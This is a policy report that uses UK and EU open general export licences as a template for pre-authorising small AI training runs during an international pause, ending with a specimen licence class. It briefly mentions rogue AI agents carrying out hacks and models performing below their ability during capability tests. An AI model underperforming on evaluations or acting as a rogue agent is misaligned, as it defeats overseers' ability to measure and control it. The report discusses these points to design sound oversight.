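# Open general export licences as a model for pre-authorised AI training during a pause

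## What an open general licence is and why it might suit AI training

An open general export licence (OGEL) is a permission that the UK government publishes in advance for a stated kind of export. It lists the goods, destinations and conditions, and any exporter whose shipment fits them may register online and ship without asking an official about the particular sale. The European Union's equivalent for dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civil and military uses, is the Union General Export Authorisation, a series numbered from EU001 upwards. Governments also issue individual licences, each to one named applicant after officials have assessed the application.

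A government that agreed to halt the largest AI training projects, while leaving smaller ones lawful, would face a similar choice. It could examine each smaller project before it starts, or publish the terms on which such projects may go ahead and check afterwards that developers kept to them. Export control is a useful comparison because the UK uses both methods side by side and has figures on them going back to 2008.

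### Why states license exports

The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) says export controls aim to keep British exports from contributing to weapons of mass destruction, a destabilising build-up of conventional arms, internal repression and serious violations of international humanitarian law. Published lists set out which items need a licence. The dual-use lists derive from international regimes such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which supplier states agree on what to control. These lists can include goods common in civilian industry, such as aluminium alloys, bearings, lasers and machine tools. An unlisted item can still need a licence if there are concerns about how the buyer will use it.

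Most of the trade these lists catch is harmless. In 2025 the UK refused 3.6% of the standard individual applications it finalised. Nearly one in five of the export applications that officials closed turned out to need no licence. If officials read every application, they will therefore spend much of their time on exports they were always going to allow. General licences exist to take some of those exports out of the queue.

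### One camera by three routes

Suppose a firm in Leeds makes thermal imaging cameras, and a factory in South Korea wants to buy one to watch for overheating machinery. The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), the UK government unit that handles export licences and inspects licence holders, routinely deals with such sales. Its *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) reports that imaging cameras were the third most commonly licensed type of non-military goods in 2025, with 371 individual licences for permanent export.

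The firm's first option is a standard individual export licence, or SIEL. To apply, the firm names the Korean factory, explains what the camera is for and attaches technical specifications. Officials sort the application, run intelligence checks and confirm that the firm has classified the camera correctly. A licensing officer then consults other departments, chiefly the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence, which judge the sale against eight published criteria. The seventh criterion, the risk that goods will reach an undesirable user or serve an undesirable purpose, was a factor in 437 refusals in 2025, far more than any other. If an adviser recommends refusal, the departments meet to discuss it, and a firm that is refused may appeal. If the licence is granted, the firm may send the stated quantity of cameras to the stated customer, usually within two years. A sale to a different Korean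 factory requires another application.

The median wait for a SIEL in 2025 was 19 working days on LITE, the newer of the ECJU's two computer systems, and 20 on SPIRE, the older one. Both systems stop the clock while the exporter answers questions, and LITE restarts it whenever the exporter amends the application, so the two figures are not strictly comparable and the firm in Leeds may wait longer than either. The ECJU aims to finish 70% of cases within 20 working days, but it managed 53% on LITE and 51% on SPIRE. In the first quarter of 2026, the medians fell to 16 working days on LITE and 18 on SPIRE.

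If the firm expects to sell cameras to Korea regularly, it can apply for an open individual export licence (OIEL), which lets that firm alone make many shipments of stated goods to stated destinations. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Open individual export licence (OIEL)* asks for proof of business need, such as a record of at least five SIEL applications a year or a contract that requires delivery in under 20 working days. The firm must also have checked whether a general licence would do. It need not normally name its customers when it applies, but it must get a signed undertaking from each end-user before the goods leave. Officials assess each application individually and aim to decide in three to six months. This is longer than the wait for a SIEL, but a successful firm can then ship for three to five years without applying again.

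The general route to South Korea opened on 25 June 2026, when the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) introduced a new dual-use OGEL. The ECJU's *Open general export licence export of dual use items* lists South Korea as a destination. The firm must first read the terms, as the ECJU's *Open general export licences (OGELs)* instructs, and check that the licence covers its camera and that it can meet every condition. Then it registers. At registration, according to the ECJU's *NTE 2026/19* (2026), a notice about two military licences of the same general kind, the exporter states where it will keep its records and where the ECJU may inspect them. The firm receives a reference number and ships the camera. If ten more Korean factories place orders the next month, the same registration covers them all, since an OGEL does not generally limit quantity and normally stays in force until the government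 revokes it.

One registration can also serve a large organisation. The University of Manchester registered for the new licence within a month and told staff in *New export licence reference for controlled exports* (2026) which two older reference numbers to stop using.

Under the general route, officials assess a class of activities once, before they publish the licence. A class here means the set of activities that a general licence permits, as defined by its inclusions, exclusions and conditions. The UK Government publishes an OGEL only when the exports in the class are consistent with the same eight criteria, and it amends or revokes the licence if that judgement changes. The exporter handles the details of each sale by classifying the goods, checking the customer and keeping records for later inspection. An exporter who breaks the conditions commits a crime with a maximum sentence of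 ten years in prison, although most cases end in a financial settlement.

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *The UK's new consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* that the ECJU added South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and the British Overseas Territories to the list after reviewing its past decisions. It had consistently approved exports to these places and found the risk low. This suggests that governments are willing to pre-authorise exports once officials have read enough individual applications to know how they would answer the next one. No government has made a comparable series of decisions about AI training.

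### How much each route carries

In 2025 the ECJU received 14,849 applications for SIELs and 444 for OIELs, and exporters made 1,192 OGEL registrations. The official statistics also give a total of 1,590 "OGEL registrations" for the year, but this evidently includes every kind of general licence. The UK Government separately lists registrations for several other general licences, including the general export authorisations inherited from EU law and the general licences for brokering, transhipment and sanctions. Adding these to the 1,192 gives 1,589.

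There are twelve SIEL applications for every OGEL registration, but this ratio is a poor measure of how much each type of licence is used. A SIEL application concerns one set of goods for one recipient, whereas an OGEL registration may cover hundreds of shipments over many years. The ratio also counts only new OGEL users, leaving out exporters who registered earlier. Exporters have made roughly 26,000 registrations across all the general licences since 2008, though some have since lapsed. A better comparison would use data on how much exporters ship under each licence. The government does not yet publish this data, but describes doing so as a long-held ambition.

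The June 2026 dual-use OGEL gives a better indication of what a general licence saves. The ECJU projects that it will spare exporters more than 500 individual applications a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs. That is a little over 3% of the SIEL applications made in 2025. The projected saving is modest, but it comes from adding a handful of destinations to existing permissions. The ECJU's *Notices to exporters* include a further expansion of military and dual-use OGELs in October 2026.

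### A pause that leaves some training lawful

A training run is one continuous process of fitting an AI model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to data. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the computers perform. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 3×10²⁴ FLOP (a 3 followed by 24 zeros) to train its V3 model.

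A pause here means an agreed halt to frontier AI training above a stated limit, with some training still permitted. The most detailed example is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would sort training runs by size, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use FLOP, which a developer can estimate in advance.

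| Size of training run | Rule in the draft agreement | Nearest export counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free: no approval or oversight | Goods that need no licence |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitored: lawful after approval of that run | Individual licence |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from special carve-outs | Embargo |

A stricter ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a model that already exists. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in around a week. At the same rate they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. The ceiling is still low by industry standards, since between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by the middle of 2025. A company that now trains at the frontier would therefore have to stop, and could lawfully do only much smaller-scale work.

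No international pause is in force, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the world lacks the tools to slow progress deliberately and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The US and Chinese presidents met in September and set up an emergency line for AI incidents, but García Herrero took the meeting as a sign that neither government intends to slow down (*The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, 2026). The White House Accord, which six American companies signed that month, contains voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

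Individual companies have moved a little further. Anthropic halted some of its own training after a series of hacks by rogue AI agents (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*), but that decision bound nobody else. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a wider pause only if it is global, verifiable and includes China (Betz 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

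The monitored band is the part of the draft agreement that matters most for a comparison with export licensing, and approval there is much more demanding than for a SIEL. Before a run starts, the government responsible must report it to the coalition's technical body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. One inspector for the United States and one for China must be present at the facility and approve the run in writing. Either may refuse or insist on changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body may later ask for copies of the partly trained model.

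A treaty between rivals would understandably start from that position, but the procedure could be very slow for the amount of computing involved. The draft's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning (adapting an existing model to a task), reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings, so developers would probably start many runs in this band. A run just over the lower limit takes about a week on 16 chips. If approval took as long as a British individual export licence does, the developer would wait four weeks to do one week's work. Inspectors would also be reading the code for small, repetitive runs when they could be watching the large ones.

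Scher and colleagues would let the technical body create carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, with a "presumption of approval" for runs in the monitored band. This is the closest the draft comes to a general licence. On a natural reading, though, the developer would still have to report each run and wait for an answer, even if approval was more likely. Under a general training authorisation, the hypothetical counterpart of an OGEL, the developer would register once and could then start any run within the published class without waiting, keeping records for inspectors to examine.

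Nobody appears to have proposed this for AI training, and the comparison with open general licences is this report's own. A related idea has circulated for some time. *AI Model Registries* (2024) recommends that developers report details of their models to a registry, including the type of training data, chosen from a list, and the amount, to within 5%. This reporting resembles the registration and record-keeping that an OGEL requires, but registering a model is different from having permission to train it.

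One obvious reason for caution is that some users of a general licence will break its terms, and officials will find out only afterwards. That is tolerable for thermal cameras, because one diverted shipment does limited damage and the firm can lose its permission before the next. But Scher and colleagues wrote their agreement to prevent an event they think must not happen even once. A general training authorisation could meet that aim only if inspectors could catch a false declaration during the run, or if the permitted class were so narrow that even the worst run a registered developer could pass off as lawful would be survivable. The model's suitability for AI training therefore depends largely on whether frontier developers could do worthwhile training on such terms, and on how often exporters with similar permission lose it for misuse.

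## Writing the permitted class

No official looks at a shipment before it leaves under a general licence, so its text has to settle in advance whatever an official would have asked about an individual application. The UK's dual-use OGEL of 25 June 2026 does this in eight pages, mostly by starting from a very long list of items and removing some of them.

### The UK licence, clause by clause

The starting list is Annex I of the dual-use regulation, which names the goods, software and technology that need a licence because of their technical characteristics. Great Britain uses a version inherited from EU law, and Northern Ireland uses the EU's current one. Each entry has a code, such as 1A005 for body armour. The letter separates equipment (A) from materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). Technology here means information, and *Open general export licence (technology for dual-use items)*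 gives blueprints, formulae, models and manuals as examples.

The entries are precise. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), one entry covers technology for uncooled turbine blades designed to operate at a gas temperature of 1,100°C or more, and a note specifies which point in the engine that temperature refers to. An engineer can tell from the design whether the entry applies, before anyone builds a blade.

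The Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU) removes from this list the items that no general licence should cover. For exports from Great Britain, these are the entries in Annex IIg, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1749* (2020) describes as a list of items excluded from all general authorisations. The EU's current counterpart includes uranium and fissile materials, human, animal and plant pathogens, genetically modified organisms and the mechanisms that separate rocket stages. It also includes everything in Annex IV, which covers items so sensitive that they need permission even to move between EU member states. The ECJU also removes 0C003, another nuclear-materials entry. Exporters cannot send any of these items under the OGEL, even to the United States.

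The permitted destinations are the 27 EU member states, 13 other countries, 11 British Overseas Territories and the Crown Dependencies. Membership of the four international control regimes did not determine which countries were included. Squire Patton Boggs note that, of the four countries added in June, South Korea belongs to all four regimes, while Singapore, Chile and Uruguay belong to none.

The ECJU excludes ten more entries for those four countries, the Overseas Territories and the Crown Dependencies. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, these include gas masks and protective suits, body armour, software for controlling or delivering intrusion software (programs that break into computers), and the technology for developing it.

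Body armour (1A005) shows how the layers combine. It is listed in Annex I and is not among the general removals. The United States is a permitted destination with no extra exclusions, so a registered firm can ship body armour there under the general licence. Singapore is also a permitted destination, but body armour is one of its ten exclusions, so the firm would need another licence.

One of the ten entries, 6A003b, covers imaging cameras and could also affect the camera maker in Leeds. The earlier example assumed that the firm's thermal camera did not fall under any of these entries. If it falls under 6A003b, the firm can still export it to Ohio on the OGEL, but would need a SIEL or another licence for its customers in South Korea.

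An exporter also may not use the licence if it knows that the items will end up outside the permitted destinations, unless someone in a permitted country will first process or work on them, or another valid licence would allow the whole journey. This wording may leave a small gap. The licence excludes exports of body armour to Singapore, but Singapore is still a permitted destination, so on a literal reading the clause does not stop body armour from travelling there through the United States. Officials would presumably treat that shipment as an export to Singapore and apply the exclusion, but the example shows how easily two sensible clauses can leave a case uncovered.

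The end-use exclusion applies to every item and every destination. It mainly concerns chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, missiles that could carry them, and certain military uses, and an exporter can fall foul of it in three ways:

- The government has told the exporter that the items are or may be intended for such a use.
- The exporter already knows that they are.
- The exporter has grounds to suspect it, and has not made all reasonable enquiries and satisfied itself that the suspicion is wrong.

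The government can use the first of these to exclude a single sale from the class without rewriting the licence. The last gives the job of investigating to the exporter, who is more likely than an official to notice that an order looks odd.

### The eight EU authorisations

The European Union publishes eight general authorisations in Annex II of its regulation. The destinations below come from the text adopted in May 2021, so they include Russia.

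| Authorisation | What it covers | Destinations | How it limits risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU001 | All of Annex I apart from the general removals | Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland with Liechtenstein, UK, US | Destination |
| EU002 | 28 listed entries, including some materials and electronics | Argentina, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey | Item and destination |
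| EU003 | Goods going back after repair, or like-for-like replacements | 22, including Brazil, China, India and Russia | Purpose, and relationship to the original end-user |
| EU004 | Goods going temporarily to an exhibition or fair | The same 22 | Purpose |
| EU005 | Telecommunications equipment with related software and technology | Argentina, China, India, Russia, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey, Ukraine | Item and destination |
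| EU006 | Listed chemicals | Argentina, South Korea, Turkey, Ukraine | Item and destination |
| EU007 | Software and technology sent within a corporate group | 16, including Brazil, India, Israel and Singapore | Relationship and purpose |
| EU008 | Certain encryption products | All except the EU001 countries, 41 named countries and any under embargo | Item design and end-user |

The range of items narrows as the destinations become less trusted. Nearly everything may go to the EU001 countries, but only 28 entries may go to the EU002 countries. EU003 and EU004 still allow much of the equipment list to go to China, because other conditions contain the risk. Under EU003, a repaired item must return to its original end-user, normally within five years of the first authorisation, and the repair may not enhance what the item can do. Under EU004, an exhibitor must bring the goods home within 120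 days, keep them under its control throughout and sell none of them.

EU008 instead sets conditions on the product's design. The encryption must use published or commercial standards approved by a recognised international body, and the user must not be able to change the encryption easily. An exporter can confirm both conditions from the specification.

These limits are easy to misread. The *Union General Export Authorisation guidance* from Ireland's Department of Enterprise describes EU002 as a permission for transfers within a company, but the regulation contains no such restriction. Exporters also have to check each authorisation separately. For South Korea, EU002 covers all of entry 1A004 (protective and detection equipment), while the UK's new OGEL excludes two parts of it. An exporter whose goods are excluded from a general licence must find another permission, but is not banned from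 exporting them.

A drafter also has to choose between listing the items a licence excludes and listing the items it covers. EU001 and the UK's OGEL cover everything in Annex I except the listed exclusions, while EU002 and EU006 cover only the items they name. The difference matters when the control list grows. The European Commission added some advanced computing chips to Annex I in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The UK planned similar additions for 1 December, according to the official notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). If a licence covers the whole list apart from exclusions, it authorises exports of a newly listed chip to its permitted destinations from the day the chip is controlled, unless officials also amend the exclusions. A licence that names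 its items doesn't cover the chip until officials add it.

Governments can accept the risk of the open approach in export control because Annex I is already a list of items that experts have examined one by one. No such list exists for training runs. A training class that permitted everything except named dangers would also permit techniques that nobody has thought of yet, so I expect a cautious drafter would use closed lists wherever possible.

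### Software and technology inside a corporate group

EU007 is the most similar of the eight to AI work, because it covers information that a company can copy at almost no cost. A border guard cannot stop a design file, and its recipient can keep it indefinitely, so the European Union limits who may hold the information and what they may do with it.

The exporter may send software or technology only to a company that it wholly owns and controls, or to a sister company under the same direct parent. That parent, and whoever ultimately controls the exporter, must be based in the EU or in an EU001 country. If the recipient is a sister company, the parent must give a binding guarantee that it will comply. The recipient may use the material only for commercial product development. The material and any resulting products must stay under the group's complete control, and no other entity may receive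 them. When the development work ends, or if another company buys the recipient, the recipient must return everything, including any new technology it developed, and delete its copies.

The authorisation also excludes software and technology related to intrusion software and to some surveillance equipment, regardless of who owns the recipient. It excludes military, police and intelligence end-users, and requires the exporter to run an internal compliance programme (standing procedures for checking its own transfers).

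Three of these conditions would carry over well to model training. The rule on control separates permission to develop something from permission to share it, and a pause could likewise allow a company to train a model but not to publish the parameters. The rule on acquisition accounts for the risk that a safe holder may become unsafe after a sale. The rule on deletion covers the technology produced by the work as well as the technology used in it, which matters because a trained model is worth far more than the file it started from.

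Deletion would need some adjustment, however, because a developer that erased a model completely would also erase the best evidence of whether it had kept to the terms. A training authorisation would have to require a sealed copy for inspectors, and that copy would need protection from theft.

The United States has recently used corporate relationships in a similar way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore. It exempts chips going to companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent if they meet certain reporting requirements.

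### One assessment for every user

Because officials assess a class only once, without knowing who will use it, the class must be safe no matter who uses it, as long as they follow the terms. Unlike a licensing officer, a drafter cannot rely on an applicant's good reputation. Even EU007, which depends heavily on who the parties are, defines them by facts such as ownership and location, which any company can establish for itself.

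The principle is more demanding for AI training than for exports. Body armour protects its wearer equally well whoever ships it, but a skilled developer gets a more capable model than an unskilled developer does from the same computers and data. Officials would therefore have to base the limits on what the world's best developer could achieve within them, and the frontier companies are the most likely to come close to that.

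The other reason is that a training class, like an OGEL, would set no limit on volume unless its drafters added a cap. A thousand developers could work within the terms at once, publish what they learned and build on each other's results. Officials would need to judge whether all of that together was safe, which is much harder than judging a single run.

An individual override is the safeguard for both problems. Under EU008, a national authority may, on national security grounds, forbid a particular exporter to use the authorisation, and the end-use clauses let officials exclude a particular transaction by informing the exporter. A training authorisation should include a similar override, but it would be a poor substitute for a well-drawn class because officials can exclude only the runs they have heard about.

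### Five ways to limit a training run

A limit on training is usable only if the developer can tell before starting a run that it qualifies, and an inspector can check afterwards that it did.

| Limit | Can the developer know beforehand? | Can an inspector check afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, by calculation | Largely, from hardware logs |
| Starting model | Yes, from a list | Yes, if the developer kept early copies |
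| Training data or domain | Yes, if the data are fixed in advance | Partly, by sampling |
| Measured capability | No | Yes, by repeating the tests on a saved copy |
| Purpose | Yes | Poorly, unless it leaves visible traces |

#### Compute

Compute is the closest thing in AI to the temperature of the turbine blade: a number that follows from the design. For the usual kind of language model a common approximation is

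C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × (7×10⁹) × (2×10¹²), or 8.4×10²² FLOP.

An inspector can check the same figure against the chips' usage logs. If 16 H100 chips perform about 10²² FLOP in a week, 160 perform about 10²³, and the run above should take them about six days. If the logs show all 160 chips busy for three weeks, the developer has to explain what else the chips were used for.

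The compute used in training is a measure of effort and a poor guide to what the resulting model can do. A developer can add a dangerous skill with very little compute by starting from someone else's powerful model, or by training a small model on a powerful model's answers (distillation). Developers can also get round a compute ceiling by splitting one large run into several small ones. As methods improve, a fixed ceiling is likely to allow more capable models. Any permitted class seems to need a compute ceiling, but the ceiling is far from sufficient.

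#### Starting model

Limiting which models developers may start from deals with the first of these evasions. Officials would publish a list of permitted models, each with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if the file is altered. Before training, the developer would check that its copy of the model produces the same code. Afterwards, an inspector could repeat a short stretch of training from the declared starting model and check whether the result roughly matches the copies the developer saved early in the run.

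A looser version, modelled on EU003, would let a developer maintain any lawful model provided that the work did not enhance its functional capability. This would be useful for fixing faults in existing frontier models. But a developer would have to test a retrained model to find out whether it had been enhanced, whereas with a repaired machine this is usually plain from the parts. The condition therefore amounts to a capability limit and has all the same difficulties.

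#### Training data and domain

Developers who assemble the whole dataset before training can know what is in it, and can later use a fingerprint of the dataset to prove that they did not swap it. A narrow domain is especially attractive because a model trained only on weather records, for example, is unlikely to learn how to write malicious software, and an inspector can check a sample to confirm that the data are weather records.

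Rules for broad collections of text are much harder to write. Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so a rule such as "no dangerous biology" would depend on automated filters, which miss some of the banned material. Recent web pages also contain a lot of AI-written text, so a flat ban on training with AI output would be almost impossible to obey. A better rule would forbid developers from deliberately generating or obtaining such output for training. Similarly, the UK's bar on onward export applies only when the exporter knows the final destination.

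#### Measured capability

Officials care about what the finished model can do, but a developer cannot measure that before training it. If the class excluded any run that produced a model above a certain score, a developer could start in good faith and find halfway through that it was breaking the law.

The solution is to replace the capability condition on entry with a duty during the run. The developer would test the model at fixed intervals and stop if a score reached a stated level. It could not know the scores before starting, but it could know that it was able to run the tests and willing to stop. EU004 works the same way. An exhibitor cannot prove on the day of export that the goods will return within 120 days, but it can undertake to bring them back.

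The comparison is imperfect because an exhibitor controls whether the goods return, while a developer does not fully control what a model learns. Capability might rise sharply between tests. A model might also perform below its ability during testing, or perform better later when someone gives it better tools or instructions. By the time a model fails a test, the dangerous model already exists and someone could steal it. The stopping level would therefore have to sit well below the level that officials fear, and limits on compute and starting models would have to be tight enough that a model is unlikely to reach the stopping level.

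Inspectors are in a better position than developers here because they can repeat the tests on saved copies and add tests that the developer has never seen. This helps to catch a developer that trained its model to fail.

#### Purpose

An inspector can judge a developer's purpose in training a model only from what the developer wrote down, and the same model may serve many purposes. EU004 avoids these problems by defining an exhibition through observable facts: several exhibitors, a fixed duration, no sale and a return date.

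In a case closer to AI, the US Bureau of Industry and Security now requires licences for exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, because they do not pose the same security threat. This exemption is defined by purpose, and it seems workable to the extent that officials can recognise a recommender from its inputs and outputs. They could not check an exemption for "beneficial research" in the same way. Purpose is more useful for excluding training runs from a class, as the end-use exclusion does, than for admitting them.

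### A specimen class

The following draft combines these limits. The numbers are illustrative, and the conditions on registration and records would sit alongside it.

1. A registered developer may start any training run that meets clauses 2 to 7 without asking for approval.
2. The run and all earlier training of the same model together use no more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs whose results the developer plans to combine count as one run.
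3. The run starts from random values or from a model on the published list, with a matching fingerprint.
4. The developer fixes the training data before the run starts. The data come from a listed domain: weather records, industrial sensor readings, road scenes or published text. They exclude genetic sequences of listed pathogens and working code for attacks on computers, and the developer has not deliberately included output from any model off the list.
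5. The developer trains at a registered facility in a participating state and keeps the model's parameters under its sole control. Supplying them to anyone else, or using the model to start a run outside this class, requires separate permission.
6. The developer runs the official tests after each tenth of the planned computing. If any score reaches the stopping level, the developer halts the run, stops using the model, seals a copy for inspectors and reports the result within 24 hours.
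7. This permission does not cover a run if the authority has told the developer that the run falls outside it. Nor does it cover a run if the developer knows, or suspects and has not ruled out by reasonable enquiry, that the model will serve to develop weapons or attack computer systems.
8. This permission lifts only the pause's restriction on training. All other laws still apply.

The ceiling in clause 2 is a tenth of the level at which the draft international agreement would prohibit training outright. Clause 2 is also stricter than the draft about existing models, because it counts the computing used to train them. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation is on the list and a developer wants to adapt it. Using 5×10²¹ FLOP for the adaptation would bring the total to 8.9×10²², which is within the class. Using 2×10²² would bring it to 1.04×10²³, and the developer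 would have to apply for individual approval. No adaptation of DeepSeek's V3 would qualify, because training V3 took about thirty times the ceiling.

Clause 5 deliberately omits the UK licence's processing exception, which lets an exporter send goods beyond the permitted destinations if someone processes them on the way. The exception presumably exists because a component is less of a concern once it has gone into a new product. Further training is also a kind of processing, but it tends to make a model more capable, so the same exception would allow the runs that a pause is meant to stop.

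Clause 4's requirement that data be fixed in advance is probably the most burdensome restriction. It excludes most reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, because the model produces much of its training data during the run. Officials could admit some of this work by listing approved tasks one at a time, as the EU lists chemicals in EU006. They would first have to decide which tasks teach a model nothing dangerous, and even fixing software bugs teaches a model how to find them.

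## Registering users and keeping records

A general licence sets out what exporters may do under it. The government relies on registration, records and reports to find out who is using the licence and what they have sent, and these work only if exporters complete them honestly.

### What an exporter declares

The Export Control Organisation's *How to register and de-register to use Open General Licences (OGLs)* (2010), a guide from the ECJU's predecessor, explains how to complete the online form. The exporter picks one or more licences from a list, enters its name and address, and names a contact with whom inspectors can arrange an audit. It then types "I AGREE" and submits the form. A company that keeps records at several sites must register each of them.

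Officials check the form and, if they have no concerns, send an acknowledgement. They don't assess any exports, because the exporter hasn't described any. According to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Using SPIRE to get an export licence*, exporters can generally start using an OGEL as soon as they have registered, and they usually don't need an end-use undertaking from the customer.

A registration shows only that a company might use a licence. The 2010 guide said that many companies had registered for licences they would probably never use, and that some believed they were registered for licences that no longer existed.

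When the ECJU issues a new version of a licence, existing registrations carry over to it. This saves thousands of companies from registering again, but a company can remain registered under terms it has never read. The carry-over also has limits. The University of Manchester registered again for the June 2026 dual-use OGEL, which merged two older licences. Exporters must also register again if they move their records to a new address, and those who forget are in breach of the licence.

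Automatic carry-over would be riskier for AI training. If officials lowered the compute ceiling, a developer that missed the announcement might start a run that had just become unlawful. A training authorisation could keep the registration valid but require the developer to confirm, before its next run, that it has read the new version.

### Registering before the first export

Article 28 of *The Export Control Order 2008* (2008) gives a new user of a general licence up to 30 days after its first export to notify the government, unless the licence provides otherwise. The Export Control Joint Unit now often departs from this default. Its *NTE 2022/10* (2022) announced that four licences would require registration before first use, and the June 2026 licence has the same rule.

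The earlier deadline makes a practical difference at the border. A staff manual from HMRC, the UK's tax and customs authority, described the old practice for one dual-use OGEL (*SGSAROA7020*). If an unregistered exporter's goods qualified, officers could release them and send a letter about registering within 30 days. An officer would have struggled to tell a newcomer from a company that had been exporting unregistered for years. If registration has to come first, an exporter without a reference number is not covered.

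Registration also helps inspectors, because that is when an exporter first notifies the address where they can examine its records. As originally made, *The Export Control Order 2008* lets them enter the premises at the most recently notified address at any reasonable hour to do so.

At the rate given earlier, 160 H100 chips would reach the ceiling in the specimen class in about a week, so a developer could finish four runs of that size before a 30-day notice was due. Requiring registration before the first run therefore seems clearly right. It need not cause much delay, because officials would not be assessing the runs themselves.

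### What the European Union leaves to its members

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 is more flexible. For most of the eight general authorisations, the exporter must notify its national authority within 30 days of its first export, but a member state may require notice before first use. A member state may also require registration, which must be automatic and which the authority must acknowledge within ten working days. Member states decide what users must report afterwards.

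The Finnish foreign ministry's *Decree on Certain Documents Related to Export Control of Dual-Use Items* (2026), which took effect in April 2026, requires exporters to notify the ministry when they first use an EU general authorisation, giving its number and their contact details. Exporters whose total dual-use exports exceeded €5 million in the previous year must also report on their use of these authorisations by 1 April each year. The ministry set this threshold to spare smaller firms the paperwork.

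A threshold based on money would work badly for AI, because a cheap training run may start from a powerful model. Total compute, counted as in clause 2 of the specimen class, would be a better measure.

Among its general authorisations, the European Union requires an internal compliance programme for EU007, which covers transfers within a corporate group. It also requires one for global authorisations, its rough equivalent of the OIEL. In both cases the company makes many transfers that no official will review individually, so the authority wants some assurance that someone inside the company is checking them. The same reasoning would apply to an AI developer that starts training runs without seeking approval for each one.

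### Records of each export

Article 29 of *The Export Control Order 2008* sets out what the user of a general licence must be able to show for each export:

- what it did, and on what dates
- what the goods, software or technology were, and the quantity of any goods
- its own name and address, and those of the recipient
- the end-user, if it knows who that is, and the supplier of the goods, if that was someone else
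- anything else the licence requires.

UK exporters using the June 2026 OGEL should keep these records for four years from the end of the calendar year of the export. That period appears in an explanatory note that is formally not part of the licence. The licence itself refers exporters to Article 29, which, as of late 2024, required three years for exports and four for brokering, or longer if the licence specified it. The EU regulation, which still applies in Northern Ireland, requires five years, so exporters there should plan for five.

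Records are harder to keep for technology than for goods, because a single project can involve thousands of emails, calls and shared files. According to Imperial College London's guidance for researchers, *Reporting and record keeping*, the ECJU does not expect a separate entry for each one. Researchers may instead describe the transfers and give approximate quantities, but they must keep evidence of every one. The college suggests using a dedicated email address for each overseas recipient and submitting a form every month.

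Large companies also fail to keep proper records. Airbus Operations paid £6,409,388 in a settlement that HMRC's *Notice to exporters 2026/17* (2026) attributes mostly to poor records under the company's OGELs, including records of controlled technology transfers. The rest was for one breach of an individual licence. The notice does not mention any technology reaching people who should not have had it. Airbus reported the failures itself and cooperated with the investigation, but they had continued "over a sustained period" before November 2022. Airbus is an experienced exporter with a great deal to lose, so its failures give reason to doubt that AI developers will keep good records without prompting.

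### Annual returns and customs references

Since 2014, users of certain open licences have had to file an annual return. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Open licence returns*, each return must state the licence, the destination, the type of end-user, the number of shipments and the year. Returns are due by the end of January, and a company that has not used a licence must file a nil return.

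The returns contain no values or quantities. A firm that sent one bearing to a factory in Mumbai and a container of bearings to another in Pune would report two shipments to commercial users in India. Firms do not have to report exports of technology.

The rules on who must file annual reports are also confusing. The Export Control Joint Unit tells all OGEL holders on its overview page to file them, but its detailed guidance lists only certain licences. The June 2026 dual-use OGEL is not on that list and does not require annual reports. It does require exporters to notify the government of permanent exports of the most sensitive items to five countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international control regime. The exporter must give the destination, control entry, date and quantity.

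Customs declarations are a more promising source of data. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/13* (2026) said that only a few OGELs required exporters to enter their licence reference on the customs system, and that the unit would add this condition to all relevant licences. The June licence includes it. The exporter also keeps the number the customs system generates for each declaration, so an inspector can check the company's records against a separate government record.

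This check does not work for technology sent electronically, because nothing passes through customs. If a company leaves an email out of its records, an inspector has no customs declaration to compare them with. Training runs have the same problem, because they don't produce customs declarations either.

### Why the UK cannot publish how much exporters use open licences

In its 2014 guidance, the UK Government promised to combine the annual returns and publish them every year. It still cannot publish usable figures. According to its annual report for 2025, some of the data reaches its systems, but not in a form that it can add up. Officials are exploring a new system with HMRC and still have to work out how complete the data is and how much detail they could release.

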